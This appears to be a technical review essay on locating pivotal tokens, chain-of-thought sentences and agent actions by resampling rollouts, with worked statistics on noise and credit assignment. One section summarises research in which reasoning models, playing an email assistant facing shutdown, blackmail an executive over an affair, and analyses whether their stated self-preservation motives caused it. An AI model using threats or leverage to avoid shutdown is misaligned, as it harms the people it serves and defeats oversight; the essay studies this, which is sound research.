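Deleting the first cliff token also led to more successes than deleting the critical token in 18 of 19 comparisons. This would be expected if the critical token usually comes after most of the damage.

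### How many cliffs are real

The new rollouts also measure each drop again, without the luck that helped to get it flagged. Averaged over all solutions, the published differences give a drop of about 0.23 in wrong solutions and 0.11 in correct ones. Every flagged drop had measured at least 0.18 the first time, so many of those in correct solutions were probably much smaller than they seemed, or not there at all.

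There is a more direct way to see this, because $V$ before a token is already a weighted average of the action values there. If the policy picks token $a$ with probability $p$, and $\bar Q$ is the weighted average value of the alternatives, then

$$|Q^b(h,a) - V^b(h)| = (1-p)\,|Q^b(h,a) - \bar Q| \leq 1-p.$$

A token that the policy picks 99% of the time can't change $V$ by more than 0.01, because nearly all the rollouts started just before it will contain the same token.

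However, Ko and colleagues class some cliffs as "deterministic", meaning that the model gave the chosen token a probability above 99%. These make up 9% of cliffs for Llama-3.2-1B and 48% for Qwen3-8B, or around 207 of the 709 overall. None of them can be a real drop of 0.18, so they must come from sampling noise or from some mismatch between the rollouts before and after the token.

The small and large Qwen models nearly always chose the same token at these cliffs, which Ko and colleagues interpret as failures shared by models in the same family. But two models would also agree on most ordinary tokens that they are sure about. When the researchers used cliffs for preference training, the deterministic ones helped least. They attribute this to the difficulty of changing a near-certain choice, but we would also expect it if most of the deterministic cliffs were false alarms.

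We can use the deterministic cliffs to estimate how many of the others are false alarms. If noise is equally likely to affect any kind of token, about 290 of the 709 cliffs are false alarms. The share of false alarms would be roughly 70% for Qwen3-8B and 12% for Llama-3.2-1B. The estimate is crude, but it fits the second measurements, in which the average drop was only 0.08 for Qwen3-8B and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B.

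The false alarms affect two other results. Ko and colleagues found that 32% of solutions with a cliff still reached the right answer, which they take as evidence that models recover, but some of these solutions probably had no real cliff to recover from. They also tested a shortcut similar to bisection, which compares $V$ only at the ends of fixed chunks. It found 41% of the cliffs with chunks of four tokens and 35% with chunks of 32. But a false cliff caused by one unlucky estimate usually disappears when that estimate isn't at the end of a chunk, so the shortcut probably misses fewer real cliffs than these figures suggest.

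### Probability and entropy as substitutes

A model's token probabilities take almost no extra compute to record, and the inequality above shows that they can at least rule out some tokens as pivotal. With a threshold of 0.2, one can skip every token that the policy sampled with a probability above 0.8, measured after applying temperature and any other sampling settings. In the solutions that Ko and colleagues studied, between 64% and 78% of tokens had probabilities above 99%, so this would remove most positions without losing any pivotal tokens.

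A low probability is weak evidence that a token is pivotal, because unlikely tokens are often just unusual wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, tokens that were not the model's first choice made up about 5% of all tokens and 53% of cliffs. A solution of 300 tokens would contain about 14 such tokens, but the model produced only 0.3 cliffs at these tokens per solution. Around one in 50 of them would therefore be a cliff, even if every cliff were real.

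Entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_a b(a \mid h) \log b(a \mid h).$$

Entropy is high when several tokens are plausible, whether or not they lead to different results. A model may give similar probabilities to "so", "thus" and "therefore" and do equally well after any of them. The same can be true of the first token of a response, as *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports.

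Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured how much the choice of next token matters at uncertain positions. They took 500 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved sometimes but not always. In one solution to each problem, they chose a position from the top 5% by entropy and ran 128 rollouts from every next token with a probability of at least 1%. On average, the best and worst tokens at a position differed by only 7.3 percentage points in success rate, and at 90% of positions the gap was no more than about 14 points.

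Even these gaps are probably larger than the true differences. With about five candidates per position and 128 rollouts per candidate, noise alone would produce an average gap of around 10 points if $V$ were 0.5, or 6 points if it were 0.9. Some of the differences must be real, because Yang and colleagues could partly predict them from the model's internal activations, and more accurately than from the tokens' probabilities. But most high-entropy tokens in this sample were clearly not pivotal.

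### From tokens to an agent's decisions

For a response written without tools, the changes in $V$ at each token add up to the final score minus the success probability at the start:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[V^b(h_{t+1}) - V^b(h_t)\right] = R - V^b(h_1),$$

where $V^b(h_{T+1})$ is the final score $R$. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses this sum to connect the change at a token to its advantage, the quantity that reinforcement learning uses to decide how strongly to encourage a choice.

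The same addition works for an agent's command, which may be dozens of tokens long. If each of 20 tokens raises $V$ by 0.015, the command as a whole raises it by 0.3 and is pivotal at a threshold of 0.2, though none of its tokens is. The effects of two pivotal tokens in one command can also cancel out. $V$ can also change when the agent isn't writing anything, such as when a test result shows that its fix has failed.

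The pivotal token may be in the agent's reasoning, before the decisive command. In the invented backup task, suppose the agent writes in its reasoning that it will use the newer backup, and then types the restore command. By then the filename in the command is almost certain, so it can barely change $V$. The pivotal token is the word in the reasoning where the agent could still have chosen either backup, and a search that covered only the commands would miss it.

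Looking for pivotal tokens also misses any mistake that the policy always makes. If the agent restored the incomplete backup every time, no token at that choice would be pivotal, even though the action gap is large. Ko and colleagues saw something similar when Llama-3.2-1B attempted 30 competition problems. It failed all of them, but there were no cliffs because $V$ never rose above 0.05. To find out whether a different choice would have helped, one has to force that choice and roll out from there.

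## Resampling sentences in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, often thousands of tokens of plans, calculations and revisions. Sentences are a convenient unit of study because a sentence, unlike a token, usually contains a whole step. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measured how much each sentence affects the final answer. It uses the term "thought anchors" for the sentences that most influence the rest of the chain.

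### From forced answers to counterfactual importance

Earlier work often measured a sentence's importance by making the model answer early, so Bogdan and colleagues started there. They stopped the model after each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and recorded 100 answers. Forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the answers just before and just after sentence $S_i$:

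$$I_{\text{forced}} = D\big(F(h_i) \,\|\, F(h_i, S_i)\big),$$

where $h_i$ is the text before the sentence and $F$ is the distribution of forced answers. This measures what the model could answer on the spot, not where its reasoning is heading. Suppose a model chooses the right method at sentence 10 and gets the result at sentence 40. Forced answers stay wrong until sentence 40, so the last calculation gets the credit, even if the model was almost certain to reach it once it had chosen the method.

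Resampling importance corrects this by letting the model finish its reasoning. It compares the final answers $A$ of 100 rollouts that start just before the sentence with those of 100 rollouts that start just after it:

$$I_{\text{resample}} = D\big(P(A \mid h_i) \,\|\, P(A \mid h_i, S_i)\big).$$

This measure extends the change in $V$ by distinguishing between all possible answers, instead of only between right and wrong ones. It has no sign, so a helpful sentence and a harmful one can get the same score.

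However, many rollouts that start before $S_i$ simply write the same sentence again in other words, and these show little about what would happen without it. Counterfactual importance keeps only the rollouts in which the replacement sentence, $T_i$, differs in meaning:

$$I_{\text{cf}} = D\big(P(A \mid h_i,\, T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, P(A \mid h_i, S_i)\big).$$

Bogdan and colleagues compared meanings using an embedding model, which gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers. They counted a replacement as different if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median in their data.

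Suppose the model writes a sentence with the same meaning in 80% of rollouts and succeeds in 90% of those. In the other 20%, it takes another route and succeeds 40% of the time. Before the sentence, $V$ is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$, so writing it raises $V$ by only 0.10. The counterfactual comparison is between 0.90 and 0.40. Measured by KL divergence, resampling importance is 0.04 and counterfactual importance is 0.75.

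As with single tokens, the change in $V$ is the difference in $V$ between the two routes multiplied by the chance of taking the other one, here $0.50 \times 0.2$. A sentence that the model was very likely to write can therefore have high counterfactual importance without being pivotal. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that resampling importance may overestimate sentences that the model keeps repeating. In this example, repeats shrink the measured change, which suggests an underestimate instead.

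The filter also discards data. If the model repeats itself in 95 of 100 rollouts, only five are left for the comparison. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain, and the upward bias of estimated KL divergence also grows.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

They applied these measures to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and chose ten challenging ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each of these they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 rollouts per sentence, an average trace would take as much text as about 7,150 full solutions, or 30 million tokens. (Their analysis left out the sentences after the model had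 settled on an answer.)

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories by their function. About a third of the sentences were calculations, which had the highest forced-answer importance. Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those where the model backtracks, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. Explicit statements of the final answer had the lowest counterfactual importance.

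One explanation is that a plan determines which calculations follow, and the model then carries them out fairly reliably. Bogdan and colleagues also measured how one sentence changes the chance that a later one appears:

$$P(\text{later sentence} \mid S_i) - P(\text{later sentence} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i).$$

One of their problems asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of a later sentence that begins the count by 39 percentage points. Further on, the model found a difference of 89 and remarked that this seemed large, which raised the chance of several later checks by about 25 points each. The trace still ended in a wrong answer. (The correct difference is 90, since there are 49 4s in the units place and the model had counted 48.)

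The embedding filter may exaggerate the contrast between plans and calculations. Two lines of arithmetic that differ in one digit probably have similar embeddings, so the filter may treat a miscalculation as a repeat of the correct line. It would then discard the replacements that show how much the calculation matters. Bogdan and colleagues do report that calculations had fewer replacements that counted as different. The KL bias is a less likely explanation because it's larger when fewer rollouts remain, so it should inflate the scores of calculations.

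They repeated the procedure with R1-Distill-Llama-8B and again found higher counterfactual importance for plans and doubts. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model, but both models were distilled from the same teacher model and tested on the same ten problems. The pattern also describes averages, so it cannot be used to identify the important sentence in a particular trace.

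### The bits in 66666

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each hexadecimal (base 16) digit corresponds to four bits, which gives 20 bits for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

In the correct trace, the model started with the shortcut and got 20. The success rate of its rollouts declined steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 12 the model even mentioned that a leading zero might affect the count. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and the success rate rose sharply. Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

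The model then worked out that 66666 is 419,430 in decimal. This lies between $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ and $2^{19} = 524{,}288$, so the number has 19 bits. The model reached that result at sentence 41, noticed the conflict with its earlier answer, and spent many more sentences checking.

Forced answers don't reveal the turn at sentence 13, because the model has only proposed a calculation there and has no new result yet. Resampling reveals it because most of the alternative sentences led to other answers. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences from resampling this position. In three of them, the model kept working with the digits or considered the conversion in general, and those rollouts ended in wrong answers. In another, the model proposed converting to decimal first, and that rollout ended in the right answer. This sentence means nearly the same as the original, so the counterfactual filter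 should exclude it.

### Comparison with attention

Rollouts use a lot of compute, so it would help to get the same ranking from the model's internals. Attention heads determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Some heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Sentences that got more attention from these heads tended to have a larger effect on later sentences when resampled, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22.

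They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. These changes correlated with the resampling results at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation was positive in nearly all the traces, so there is some agreement, but a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. The measures also have different weaknesses. A sentence's position affects how much attention it gets, and blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

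*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the attention score on a smaller model from the same family and again found that many influential sentences are plans or self-reflection. This supports the attention result but does not test whether those sentences change the answer.

Finding which earlier sentences a given piece of text depended on takes less compute. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from a finished trace and measured how much less probable the remaining sentences became. For 144 sentences, this takes roughly 150 passes through the model instead of 14,400 rollouts. In tests on four models, this method predicted the model's behaviour better than blocking attention did. But because the later text stays fixed, the method cannot detect when the model would have reached the same answer by another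 route.

### When a removed idea comes back

Even counterfactual importance only guarantees that the idea is missing from one sentence, and the model can bring it up again in the next. If it hadn't proposed decimal conversion at sentence 13, it might have done so at sentence 16, and many of the rollouts without sentence 13 would still have succeeded.

In the earlier example, the chance of success was 0.9 with the idea and 0.4 without it. If the idea returns later in 90% of the rollouts that start with a different sentence, the success rate across all of those rollouts is 0.85, so the original sentence appears to raise the chance of success by only 0.05.

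| Change in the chance of success | Idea never returns | Idea returns in 90% of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| One different sentence | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Idea absent from the whole chain | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The effect can also appear at the wrong sentence. If the model has several chances to think of the conversion, removing any early mention changes little, and the last chance seems decisive.

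Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by resampling repeatedly:

1. Remove the sentence and let the model continue from there.
2. Find the new sentence that is closest in meaning to the removed one.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add 1 to the count, cut the chain at that sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

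The count is the sentence's resilience. The rollouts in which the idea stays absent give a stricter measure, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance:

$$I_{\text{cf++}} = D\big(P(A \mid h_i,\, T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \geq i) \,\|\, P(A \mid h_i, S_i)\big).$$

A sentence can be resilient without being important, since a model may keep generating a remark that has no effect on its answer. Resilience also depends on how much text is left, because a longer continuation has more chances to contain a similar sentence by accident.

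The formula can also be biased by rollout length. Keeping only the rollouts in which the idea never came back would favour short ones, where it had little time to reappear, and short rollouts may succeed more or less often for other reasons. Resampling each time the idea returns reduces this bias because it changes the chain at that point instead of discarding the whole rollout.

### Self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

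Macar and colleagues used these measures on a scenario from Anthropic's research on "agentic misalignment". The model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive, Kyle, is having an affair and will wipe it at 5 p.m. Some models threaten to expose him. In their reasoning they may state, for example, that their main goal is to survive, which suggests that a wish for self-preservation caused the blackmail.

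The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. All kinds of sentence seemed about equally important when measured by ordinary counterfactual importance, but under the stricter measure plans stood out as important and sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect. These self-preservation sentences were also the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling.

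Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome split evenly, this would be a change of two to four percentage points. With 100 rollouts on each side, sampling noise alone would add about 0.01, so either the outcomes were lopsided or the estimates pooled more data. In a separate test, inserting statements about self-preservation also barely changed the rate of blackmail.

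Plans score high partly by definition, since the model is unlikely to threaten Kyle if nothing in the chain resembles a plan to do so. But it can easily threaten him without writing that it wants to survive. The low score for self-preservation is more informative because it suggests that those sentences were mostly commentary on a decision the model would have reached anyway.

The models may still have had such a motive. The emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt throughout, so the reason for a statement about survival remains after the statement is deleted. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and acknowledge that a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes. They also studied self-preservation mainly in this one scenario.

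### Influence without a decisive sentence

Some influences on a model's answer don't appear in any single sentence of its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favours a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of reasoning that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they pasted longer and longer portions of the chain into a prompt without the hint and ran 100 rollouts from each portion.

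The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the chain. Each sentence shifted the reasoning slightly, for example by recalling one fact rather than another. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint. A search for a pivotal sentence in such a chain could find nothing, even though the chain as a whole led the model to the wrong answer.

Measuring small effects like these requires using rollouts differently. To study how a model screened résumés, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé and ran only one rollout from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions within each group. Sentences noting that the decision was only whether to interview the candidate raised that rate by up to 7.5 percentage points, while many other groups changed it by one or two. Pooling makes such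 small effects measurable, but it gives only the average effect of a kind of sentence, which may differ from the effect of one such sentence in a particular run.

### Resampled and inserted text

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by inserting a sentence they wrote themselves. This is simpler than resampling, but the model might never have written that sentence at that point. Macar and colleagues call such edits off-policy. To make on-policy edits, they sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those that expressed what they wanted, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

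In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, hand-written sentences had little effect on the final decision, as did sentences from other models or from other chains by the same model. On-policy sentences had larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 25% of the hand-written sentences and 11% of the on-policy ones.

The source of a sentence cannot by itself affect the rollouts, because the same words after the same prefix give the same distribution. The difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the context. "But is that ethical?" may change the rollouts much more if the model has just proposed a threat than if it has just been listing emails. On-policy sampling produces sentences that fit the context, but they may also contain more than the intended doubt.

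The advantage of on-policy sentences is less clear in mathematics. On MATH problems, the model ignored 32% of on-policy sentences but only 9% of hand-written ones. The on-policy sentences still had a slightly larger average effect on the text that followed. A hand-written correction to a calculation probably needs less context than an objection to a plan.

Inserted text can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started a model's reasoning with rambling, a wrong solution, or a solution to an unrelated or slightly altered question. They tested R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on maths, science and coding. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%. The larger models recognised irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly when asked directly, but they often continued it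 when it appeared as their own. With short irrelevant openings, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and full solutions to an altered question. Accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. In 29 of 30 failures that Yang and colleagues read, the model reconsidered at least once, but it only checked details within the irrelevant line of thought.

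By contrast, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that nine models nearly always recovered from changes to their reasoning. They took correct chains, cut them at five points from 10% to 90% of the way through, and in most tests added or corrupted a single step. The insertions included false facts, wrong reasoning and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Most models still got the right answer in at least five of eight rollouts on almost every problem.

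The two results are compatible. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the inserted text was all the reasoning the model had. Von Recum and colleagues left the model's earlier work in place, so the model could return to it. They also used only problems that every model had already solved, so $V$ was probably high before the edit.

Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait", and could take many extra tokens. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Wikipedia paragraph made the rest of the chain 54% longer on average. Having another model paraphrase the chain so far was meant to be harmless, but it caused the most consistent harm. The paraphrase removed expressions of doubt, and the reasoning model continued in the same confident style, often stopping much earlier. This is a problem for any measure that treats sentences with the same meaning as interchangeable, though the paraphrase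 changed the whole chain so far rather than one sentence.

Recovery from the same damaged chain also depended on which model continued it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% to 99% of problems, whether it or a weaker model had written the chain. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered on 65% to 68%, even when QwQ-32B had written the chain. A harmful sentence that is pivotal when the small model is the base policy may therefore barely matter when QwQ-32B is.

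## Resampling actions in an agent's run

Researchers can resample an agent's tool calls much as they resample sentences, but each call also gets a reply from the environment, and that reply may differ each time. A call can also change files or databases, so researchers have to restore those as well as the text. In addition, many differently worded calls do the same thing.

The wording of a tool call doesn't reliably indicate its effect. Very different search commands may return the same lines from the same files, and changing one digit of a filename in a restore command may bring back a different backup.

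If researchers don't group equivalent calls, a choice looks less important than it is. In the invented backup task, suppose the agent has five equally likely ways of writing the command for the complete backup. If researchers compare a run only with rollouts whose command text differs, four in nine of those rollouts still restore the complete backup, and 45% of all the rollouts in the comparison succeed. The choice then seems worth 0.50 instead of 0.90. The action gap shrinks even more, because the "next best action" may be the best action worded differently.

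It is safer to run each call from the same restored state, compare the results, and group the calls by effect. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites that automatically record what an agent's clicks, typing and scrolling amount to, such as a search or the opening of an item's page. The six agents they tested took between 1.5 and 2.7 interface steps for each recorded action. Ordinary websites keep no such record, so researchers would have to write their own grouping rules.

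### The action's part and the reply's part

$V$ can change when the agent makes a call and again when the reply arrives. With the action value $Q$ in between, the total change splits into two parts:

$$V^b(h_{t+1}) - V^b(h_t) = \underbrace{Q^b(h_t, a_t) - V^b(h_t)}_{\text{action's part}} + \underbrace{V^b(h_{t+1}) - Q^b(h_t, a_t)}_{\text{reply's part}}$$

Each rollout used to estimate $Q$ restores the state before the call and makes the same call again, so the reply can vary. Each rollout used to estimate the new $V$ starts after the recorded reply.

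Suppose an agent searches the web when $V$ is 0.50. The search returns a useful page 30% of the time, which raises $V$ to 0.80, and otherwise $V$ falls to 0.40. $Q$ is therefore $0.3 \times 0.80 + 0.7 \times 0.40 = 0.52$. When the search returns the useful page, $V$ rises by 0.30, of which 0.02 is due to the decision to search and 0.28 to the result. With 64 rollouts per estimate, the 0.28 is about 3.5 standard errors, but detecting the 0.02 at two standard errors would take about 5,000 rollouts per estimate.

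The action's part averages to zero over the actions the policy might have taken, and the reply's part averages to zero over the replies the call might have got. The action's part is small if the policy nearly always makes the same call, for the same reason that a near-certain token can't change $V$ much. The reply's part can be large even then. Suppose an agent always downloads a file at step 3 and the server times out 20% of the time. If the agent succeeds in 90% of runs when the download works and 10% when it doesn't, $V$ is 0.74 both before and after the agent makes the request, and a timeout lowers it to 0.10.

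If software tests always give the same result on the same files, the measured $V$ falls when the agent makes a faulty edit, several steps before the agent sees the test fail. Rollouts that start just before the test already contain that edit, so $V$ is already low by then, even though the failure appears to come from the environment.

### Credit for luck in a deterministic sandbox

In a deterministic sandbox, the same call from the same state always gets the same reply. $Q$ then equals the new $V$, so the reply's part of the change in $V$ is zero and the action gets all the credit or blame. For example, if $V$ before the web search is again 0.50, but the search runs on a saved copy of the web in which this query always returns the useful page, any change from 0.50 is credited to the action.

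| Search and result | $V$ before | $Q$ | $V$ after | Action's part | Reply's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web, useful page | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Live web, no useful page | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Saved copy, useful page | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |

Researchers who store search results to make their experiments repeatable also change what their estimates mean, because the agent had no more reason to expect the useful page in the saved copy than on the live web.

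Chung and colleagues' websites are deterministic, and many of their tasks include decoys that look like the target in a list of results and differ only on their own pages. Suppose four listings look the same and the agent can open only one before it has to buy. $V$ is 0.25 before the agent opens a listing and rises to 1 if it opens the right one, so the action's part is 0.75 even though the agent guessed blindly.

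Shuffling the hidden details among the four listings in every rollout would fix this. $Q$ would then be 0.25 whichever listing the agent opens, and the reply would get all the credit. The shuffled rollouts show whether the agent chose well given what it knew, while the unshuffled ones show what another click would have led to. The shuffle must leave everything the agent has already seen unchanged. This is easy on a website that generates its own items but hard in a copy of a real codebase.

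### Replacing steps in failed runs

Researchers who want training data can avoid measuring every call by testing only the steps that look like mistakes. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, did this with CK-Pro-8B, an eight-billion-parameter agent that browses the web and works with files:

1. Run the agent on training tasks and keep the runs that fail.
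2. At every step of a failed run, have a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, propose five alternative actions from the same history.
3. Have Claude score the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. Execute each high-scoring alternative in place of the original action, and let the agent finish the task by itself.
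5. If the new run succeeds, save the alternative and the original as a preference pair.

They then trained the agent on these pairs with DPO. The agent has to finish each run itself, so the procedure drops any alternative action that only a stronger model could have followed up.

After up to two rounds of this, the agent's score rose from 35.9% to 49.5% on the text-only questions of GAIA, a test for general assistants, and from 23% to 29% on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 hard search tasks. The best rival training method reached 44.6% on GAIA. Both tests are small, and since GAIA has only 103 text-only questions, the lead over that rival is about five questions.

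The execution test seems worth the extra tokens. Training on all 4,126 pairs identified from Claude's scores, without executing anything, gave 43.6% on GAIA, while training on the 671 pairs that passed the test gave 49.5%. Li and colleagues report that the whole procedure used 19% more tokens to build training data than scoring every step did, not counting the original runs.

These counts also roughly indicate how well a model's scores predict executed results. If the 671 pairs came from the 4,126 replacements that Claude favoured, only about 16% of those replacements led to a success. When the researchers skipped the scoring and executed alternatives directly, they got 1,967 pairs, so the filter probably discarded about two thirds of the alternatives that would have worked. Training on those 1,967 pairs gave 48.5%, about one question fewer.

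It is less clear how much of the improvement came from finding the right steps. When the successful alternatives came from the agent itself instead of Claude, the score rose to only 42.7%, half the gain with Claude's alternatives. An action in this set-up can include reasoning as well as a tool call, so Claude's replacement may also contain a better plan for the rest of the task. That makes the replacement useful for training, but it changes more than the tool call.

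### Runs that would have recovered anyway

Success after replacing an action is weak evidence that the original action was at fault, because the agent might also have succeeded with the original action on another try. Suppose the choice of action at some step doesn't affect the outcome, and 20% of rollouts from there succeed. If Claude scores all five alternatives highly, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The step then counts as critical even though the replacement made no difference.

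The remedy is to rerun the original action as many times as the alternatives. Li and colleagues do not do this, so their 671 pairs probably include some original actions that failed only by chance. That matters less for training than for explaining why a particular run failed.

*ToolAnchor* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) did include a control. The researchers had given new image tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter search agent, which mostly kept using its old ones. A teacher model read each failed run in full and named the round where a different decision was most likely to help. In a separate step, the teacher wrote a new thought and action for that round, given only the history before it. The environment executed the action, and the agent continued from there. The researchers tried this on 100 failed runs from each of two datasets. As the control, they let the agent continue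 from the original context.

| Agent continues from | Success, text search | Success, visual search |
|---|---|---|
| Original context | 4% | 11% |
| Context revised by GPT-5 | 6% | 17% |
| Context revised by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 23% |

The revisions helped, but nearly half of Gemini's successes on visual search and about two thirds of GPT-5's would be expected without any change. With 100 runs per cell, only Gemini's improvement on visual search is larger than two standard errors.

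To build their training data, Liu, Bi and colleagues accepted a revision if at least one of three rollouts succeeded, and 33.67% of revisions passed. Based on the success rates in the table, the original context would pass the same test in up to 12% of text searches and 30% of visual ones. The researchers then asked another model whether each success was due to the revision. It approved 95% of them, far more than we would expect from how often the original context passes. A model that reads a successful run can easily find a reason why the changed step mattered.

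### Asking a model to name the step

In failure attribution, a model reads a failed run and names the step responsible. This takes one or a few model calls instead of hundreds of rollouts. The control experiment gives some evidence that the named steps are worth changing, but it tests the choice of step and the quality of the replacement together. Liu, Bi and colleagues also compared the teacher's choice of round with a random round, the first round with an error and the last one. The teacher's choice led to the most recoveries, so some of the benefit comes from the choice of round and not just from the help of a stronger model.

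In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to identify the earliest wrong turn in its own failed runs, comment on it and retry from that point. In Minesweeper, up to 83.8% of these retries succeeded, compared with 58.9% for a similar method that restarts from the beginning. Retrying from random points produced fewer useful training comparisons than restarting did, so the choice of turn seems to matter.

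However, a successful retry doesn't show that the named turn was a bad decision. The agent writes its remark after seeing how the run ended, and the restored board presumably has its mines in the same places. An agent that hit a mine on an unavoidable guess can therefore go back one turn and avoid that square. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on locating the turn accurately, but retry success measures this accuracy only indirectly. In ToolAnchor, the teacher at least has to write the new action without knowing what happened later.

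The system in *SE-Agent* (2025) has a model criticise complete attempts at a software task, rewrite them and combine the best parts of several. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 61.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. But a rewritten run can differ from the original at dozens of steps, so its success doesn't show which criticisms were correct or how much any one step mattered.

The step that a human reader would blame is an imperfect alternative for checking the model's choice, because $V$ does not necessarily drop at a visible mistake. This was also true of the maths solutions, but an agent that can undo its actions has even more chances to recover.

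### Comparing successful and failed runs

If the same task has both successful and failed runs, one can look for the point where they part without running anything new. Chung and colleagues define the bifurcation point as the last state that a successful and a failed run share. This depends on grouping actions by their effect, because two agents almost never click and type in exactly the same way. The researchers sorted these points into three types:

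- *Wrong branch*: the two runs take different actions, and neither action finishes the task.
- *Delayed commit*: the successful run finishes the task at this point, for example by placing the order, and the failed run carries on.
- *Premature commit*: the failed run finishes here, and the successful run carries on.

When a failed run took a wrong branch, it most often did so by opening an item's page (33% to 79% of cases, depending on the agent). GUI-Owl went wrong by using a filter in 31% of cases, while Fara and UI-TARS often went back to searching. Agents that finished too early had mostly failed to open further pages or look at other parts of the site.

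A wrong branch is not necessarily the decisive error, although Chung and colleagues describe this analysis as locating that error. Any successful run and any failed run of the same task must diverge somewhere, even if the branch has no effect on $V$. Suppose two agents open different but equally harmless pages at step 3, and one of them buys the wrong item at step 12. Because the recorded state includes the details an agent has seen, the two runs may never share a state again after step 3. The analysis would then place the failure nine steps too early.

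The evidence is much better when one of the runs ends at the shared state. In a delayed commit, the successful run ends there, and because the websites are deterministic, the failed agent would also have succeeded if it had taken the same final action. In a premature commit, ending at the shared state is certain to fail, and the other run shows that success was still possible. Success may still have been unlikely, particularly if the other run came from a stronger agent.

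Each side of a wrong branch has only one result, which amounts to estimating each $Q$ with a single rollout. One could check the branch by returning to the shared state, forcing each of the two actions, and letting the same agent finish many times. This is fairly easy on the websites, and even a few dozen rollouts would distinguish the harmless detours from the branches that make the agent fail the task.

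### Scoring an action from the text

A model can also estimate the value of an action from a description of it. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies decision models, which answer a question with a choice or a probability instead of written text. It uses ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop. In one question, the models are asked for the probability that the task will succeed if the agent takes a given action and then continues with the same policy. That probability is $Q^b(h, a)$ by definition, so one could check the answers directly against rollouts.

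The researchers instead checked whether actions that complete a subgoal got higher scores than actions that do nothing, and whether training on the scores helped. Neither test measures how close the scores are to $Q$. Completing a subgoal hardly changes $V$ if the policy was bound to complete it anyway, while a useless action can lower $V$ considerably when the agent is about to run out of steps.

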